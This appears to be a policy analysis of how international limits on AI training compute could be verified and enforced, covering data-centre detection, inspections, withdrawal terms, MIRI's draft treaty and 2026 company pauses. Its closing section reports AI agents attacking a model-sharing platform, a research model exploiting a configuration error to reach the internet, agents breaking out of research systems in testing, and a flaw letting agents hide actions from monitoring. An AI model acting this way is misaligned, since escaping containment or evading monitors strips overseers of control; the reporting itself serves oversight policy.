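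Delays of a year or two would be far too long under most AI limits, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within hours or weeks. But criminal cases are a harsh test of how quickly a build-up can be detected, because prosecutors need proof that will stand up in court, whereas a treaty partner could demand an inspection on suspicion. China also does not forbid the sale of these chips, so its authorities have little reason to help. An agreement could require them to help, though a government that wanted to cheat would have far greater means than any smuggling ring.

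The restrictions the United States added in November address some of these gaps. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Data centres and their suppliers must also check who owns and controls their customers.

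### Finding undeclared sites

A large site holding uncounted chips is easy to notice because it needs a lot of power and cooling. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings and the time each site would need for a forbidden training run, assuming the same useful speed per chip as earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can searchers find it from outside? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
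|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large industrial plant | Yes, and it is difficult to hide | 2.8 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly, if nobody hides it | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | Much less often | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | 4 months | 320 years |

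Four of the eight proposals set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A high limit is much easier to police, and the level chosen largely determines whether searches from outside are good enough. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need more than three years to exceed the highest limit but little more than a day to exceed the lowest.

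The evidence for a dividing line at 10 MW is thin. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and none below, but the sample had only four sites below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 100 kW. A hidden cluster using around 100 kW would also resemble millions of ordinary businesses. Searchers also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government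 hiding something could block. Sound and vibration sensors have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. More efficient chips will also make searching harder. If the next chips did 2.5 times as much work per watt, a 10 MW site would hold 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Naval attachés in the 1930s could count battleships but not weigh them, and a satellite image similarly shows a building but not how much computing power is inside.

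People who work at a site may reveal violations that images can't show. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could expose almost any kind of violation, from secret chip production to forbidden research. These methods work best for large projects. If each person who knew the secret had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 such people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with ten people would have about a 10 percent chance. The real chance would depend heavily on the country, since few people will report a violation if their government is behind it and can punish their families.

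### Telling training from permitted use

Inspectors at a declared site know how many chips it has but not necessarily what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the operator logs all the work its chips have done. Inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, then check whether the remaining chip time would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

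When the limit is low, inspectors must verify almost all of a site's computation. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s can do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of useful work. If inspectors verify 99 percent of it, the remaining 1 percent is nearly eight times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a forbidden run, they would have to verify about 99.9 percent. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would not need to verify anything that quarter, because the site could not reach the limit in 90 days.

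Inspectors could verify the log by re-running samples of the declared work and comparing the results. They could also measure a site's power use, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation, and that re-running declared work helps.

A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, which would save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But they judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed were not ready and needed years of research. Until those methods are ready, they would use more physical access instead, such as resident inspectors.

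Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that governments could prevent violations at monitored sites, partly because the power could be cut as a last resort if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. This would work technically, but it would also stop all the permitted work at the site. A government would probably accept some doubt about how the chips are being used rather than close its largest data centres.

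### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, partly because they differed over how much doubt about compliance to accept. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites, which would also have given them a chance to spy. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

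Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, not findings from seismology. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would give them a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and three would give them a 37 percent chance. Seismic data cannot show whether a 37 percent chance is enough to deter a government.

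The odds would be much worse for AI. If one hidden cluster were among 10,000 buildings that each used 1 MW, twenty random inspections a year would have a 0.2 percent chance of reaching it. Inspectors would need leads from sales records, satellite images or informants.

Daley argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which sites serve its military, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Governments that fear such leaks restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. AI may speed up this cycle, because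 better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data, even years after inspectors collected it.

The cycle is plausible but not inevitable. Both the INF Treaty and New START allowed intrusive inspections of missile sites. But missile bases are separate from civilian industry, whereas one AI data centre may serve companies, scientists and an intelligence agency on the same day. Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, but a government that expected to gain a lasting lead would have little reason to open its data centres.

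### Checking without exposing secrets

Engineers hope to ease this conflict by letting inspectors check claims without seeing the secrets behind them. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, is a calculation that shows that a statement is true, such as that a training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and reveals nothing else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure processors attached to AI chips could check work in a similar way. Inspectors could also re-run samples of declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the samples secret. For tests of finished models, a protected environment on the chip could run only code that both sides had approved and hide each side's sensitive data from the other.

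These methods answer only part of Daley's objection. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but notes that it does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart concede that today's chips may not be secure enough against such an opponent and that a data centre that all parties trust would be hard to achieve. These methods also cannot stop a rival from combining what inspectors are allowed to see with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. Daley would therefore require that inspected parties be able to check what data inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

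Secrecy is less of an obstacle to counting chips than to checking what they do. An inspector who counts racks and reads serial numbers learns roughly how much computing power a country has, which outsiders already estimate from sales data, but nothing about its algorithms. This is an argument for combining a limit on chip stocks with a rule against rebuilding them, instead of limiting only training runs. Military and intelligence sites are an exception, because even the number of chips there may be secret.

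Daley also recommends that governments test verification methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That work took two decades, which is much too long for AI, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that might begin unofficially. Chip counting would be a sensible first test, because inspectors from both countries could practise at a few commercial data centres without seeing any code.

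## What happens after a violation, a withdrawal or an expiry?

A party can get free of a limit by breaking it, withdrawing from the agreement after giving notice, or waiting for the agreement to expire. After a violation, the others must establish what happened and respond before the violator finishes a dangerous model. A withdrawal is lawful, so the others have nothing to punish, but the departing state may own chips that it could buy only because it was a member. An expiry frees all parties on the same day, and they can all prepare for it openly.

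If a treaty doesn't say what happens after a violation, a withdrawal or an expiry, general rules apply, and they suit AI badly. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or end it. If A has 80,000 chips under a ceiling of 50,000, B could then buy 30,000 more, but this wouldn't remove A's extra chips. B would also normally have to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Article 70 releases a departing state from further duties unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the state could keep every chip it had acquired.

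### Settling a dispute

Scher and colleagues adapted their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and made it faster. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the convention. If the accuser wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the executive council for help, including a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search people and vehicles that left in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

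If the accused state used its full five days, the procedure would take at least six days. In that time a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's limit. A state could avoid most of that delay by requesting an inspection immediately, which the draft allows. But the council has no deadline for its decision, so the work at a suspect site could be finished while the members deliberate.

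If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Giving up hardware is the most useful remedy for a forbidden build-up because it reverses the violation. The draft doesn't specify how much hardware a violator would lose. Negotiators could set the penalty at twice the excess. If A were caught with 80,000 chips, it would then end up with 20,000 and be worse off than if it had complied.

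### Protective actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft would let any member take "protective actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence or is about to, even if that state never joined the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting state would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Unless time was short, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

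A secret purchase of 30,000 chips would not clearly justify such action, because the evidence must point to activities aimed at superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the parallel text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes that aim easier to prove by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation has it. The presumption does not cover the accumulation of chips.

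Scher and colleagues ground protective actions in the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many lawyers would reject this argument because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members might be able to consent in advance to action against themselves, but that consent would not cover non-members. Scher and colleagues prefer to put the threat in writing because deterrence depends on clear incentives and the text can restrict misuse. The main check on misuse is a review by the executive council afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

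### What a departing state must give up

Under MIRI's draft, chips stay restricted after a withdrawal. A state may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must either move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the executive council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. This applies to chips the state owned before it joined and to those it gained afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties.

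A small country that depended on imported chips might comply with a requirement to surrender or disable its chips after withdrawing, but it is hard to imagine the United States doing so. If the United States held 72 percent of the estimated 49 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, it would have to surrender or disable about 97,000 a day for a year, just after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave the agreement.

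The other parties would also have to certify that the departing state could no longer develop or run models above the agreement's thresholds. Nobody could honestly certify this, because the state could keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and copies of published models, and its engineers would still know how to train new ones. In practice, the clause serves mainly as a warning that a departing state remains subject to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

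Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or place important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. They could also fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments.

The value of such a lock depends on how long each approval lasts. If it lasts 30 days, a violator with 100,000 chips could perform up to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the chips stopped. To prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, approvals would have to expire within three hours, and a brief communications failure could then shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on. A permanent switch acts faster but could make a crisis worse, since each government might want to use its switch before the other did. The owner would also have physical access to the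 locks and plenty of time to look for ways around them.

### When an agreement expires

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These conditions appear in the accompanying report, not in the articles, so the council would have to agree on an amendment to end the limits. Either government could keep the limits in force indefinitely by refusing to agree, and the other could then escape them only by withdrawing.

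A fixed term is easier to accept but needs rules for the period after it ends. Inspections under the INF Treaty and New START stopped years before the limits did. An AI agreement with an end date should instead continue chip registers, notices of purchases and inspections for perhaps two years after the ceiling lapses. Each side could then see whether the other was replacing old chips or starting a race. The text would need to set a separate duration for these duties.

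### Tightening the thresholds

In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can respond to better algorithms by making emergency changes to the FLOP thresholds, the monitored cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approves them.

Suppose researchers find a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, which is one estimate of the transformer's effect. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³. If either the United States or China refused to approve the change, the limit would return to 10²⁴ on day 31. A single lawful run could then reach a capability that previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

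The draft does not specify whether the technical body may reissue a lapsed change, or whether the council members' general veto over its decisions applies during the 30 days. It also gives owners no time to adapt to a change, because the 120 days for registering clusters start when the agreement enters into force. If, several years later, the body lowered the monitoring limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, an unregistered cluster of 12 would immediately put its country in breach.

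For slower changes, the technical body could test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds were still safe. Amendments would need only the council's consensus, so other members could make suggestions but not vote. The If Anyone Builds It text has a council of 15 that decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Under that text, one government could not undo an emergency change, though any single member could block an amendment to the treaty's main text.

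### Why the draft restricts research

Lowering the thresholds cannot offset advances in research forever. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. Without them, the thresholds would eventually have to cover home computers, which they think it would be wrong to monitor even if it were possible. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, could need far less computing power.

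The draft would restrict research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A research division would either prohibit a project or allow it under monitoring. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis could continue if it didn't advance general capabilities. This boundary would be hard to draw because a method that makes training a medical model more efficient might do the same for a chatbot.

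Enforcement would focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might reveal a large project, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed. Monitoring researchers beyond the leading companies would also involve many more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

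Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it. But jobs may do more than penalties to stop such knowledge from spreading. In 1994 an international centre began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. An AI agreement could likewise fund other work for researchers whose projects it ended. Such measures have to come early, because a violator will still know the methods it has learned after it surrenders its chips.

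### Which responses could stop a violator?

The possible responses differ in how quickly they work and whether a government would dare to use them:

| Response | Time to take effect | Credibility against the United States or China | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months or years | Limited, since both economies would suffer | Moderate |
| Loss of chip supply | At once for new chips, years for old ones | High while few factories make them | Moderate |
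| Matching build-up | Months | High | High |
| Automatic return of penalties | Days or months | High if nobody can block it | Moderate |
| Forcible disruption | Hours or days after a decision | Very low | Very high |

Cutting off the supply of chips works best when inspectors catch a violation early, after the violator has ordered chips but before it has received them. It does little against a party that already has enough chips. If chips last five years, a party whose chips are a typical mix of ages could lose access to new ones in January 2027 and still have about 86 percent of its computing power three years later.

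Escalator clauses in naval treaties let a country match a rival's build-up, which made some sense because the main danger was being outgunned. Matching would also make sense for AI if governments mainly feared military inferiority. But if they fear losing control of a powerful model, a second country racing to build one adds to the danger. A country might still threaten to match its rival, to show that cheating would bring no lasting lead, but it would have to hope it never had to carry out the threat.

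Automatic penalties avoid the need for a new political decision when one would be hardest to make. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran showed that such penalties can overcome a great power's opposition, though the sanctions did not bring back the inspectors. An AI agreement could set automatic penalties that increase with the seriousness of the violation. A late declaration might suspend a party's chip deliveries for a month, and if chips were missing without explanation, deliveries might stop until inspectors found them. A forbidden training run might restore export controls in full. The smaller penalties would be easier to use because they wouldn't end the agreement.

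Force is the only response that could stop a training run already under way on a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be believable only if leaders thought the model was comparably dangerous. They would also have to trust their evidence, and governments badly misjudged theirs before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

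### When the violator holds a veto

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, and any penalty from the council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was the model for the draft, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours.

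While the council had only two members, excluding the accused from the vote would leave the accuser to decide alone. The 15-member council avoids this, but Washington and Beijing would each have one vote and could lose to a coalition the other had organised, so neither is likely to accept it. It would be more realistic to let each of them demand a few inspections a year, perhaps five of the 20, that nobody could veto.

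Even without this change, the innocent party could respond. Each government could use its veto over the technical body to stop chip transfers to the other, and its inspectors could refuse to approve the other's training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither step requires a finding of guilt, and both could take effect within a day. They are a good response to a suspicious shortage of chips. The United States did something similar in 1976, when it made the Soviet Union hold back new submarines until it had dismantled old launchers. A violator willing to ignore the whole agreement could ignore the refusals too, but foreign factories might still decline to supply it.

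Governments could also use these powers for unrelated ends. China, for example, could hold up American chip deliveries during a trade dispute and cite vague doubts about compliance. Requiring a government to state its reasons, and letting each refusal lapse after a month unless the government offered new evidence, would limit this abuse.

### The company pauses of 2026

No state has yet had to enforce an AI limit on another, so the closest recent experience comes from companies that stopped their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of August 18, cited a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for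 release and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

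OpenAI chose these conditions and decided that it had met them. It announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A treaty would need someone other than the party under suspicion to approve a restart before it happened.

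Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later postponed pretraining its next model until January. Like OpenAI, it decides for itself when to resume.

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's conduct in August was therefore more cautious than the new policy suggests. But a pledge that depends on having a lead is weakest in a close race, when pausing would set a company back most and other companies most need reassurance.

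These cases show that a willing company can stop and restart training within weeks. They reveal little about how a government would behave if a rival told it to stop training and it wanted to continue.

### The White House accord and antitrust law

The accord of September 29 lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. It does not limit training, chips or the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company could therefore choose its own auditor and standard, and an auditor who found a serious fault would have no power under the accord to stop a training run.

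The wording would make the accord hard to enforce even if it were a contract. It says "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former American official who negotiated security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security News Wire that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove a breach of them. The firmer word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports that the text also says, somewhat more strongly, that the companies "are committed to doing this", and suggests that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might face a consumer-protection case for the false claim, but not for the missing audit.

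The companies could try to write a stricter agreement, with a shared ceiling on training compute and penalties for breaking it. American antitrust law is the main obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight says a joint promise to slow development could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's sole purpose, it would probably find the agreement illegal without weighing the safety benefits. A promise to fund safety research together while each company set its own pace would be much safer legally, but it would not limit development.

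Existing antitrust exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on training compute, the kinds of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, but he acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. If chip suppliers agreed to refuse to supply a company that broke the ceiling, their agreement could also count as an illegal boycott. A company can still pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, or accept outside evaluators. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting safety agreements, or by imposing the ceiling itself so that companies would not need to agree on one.
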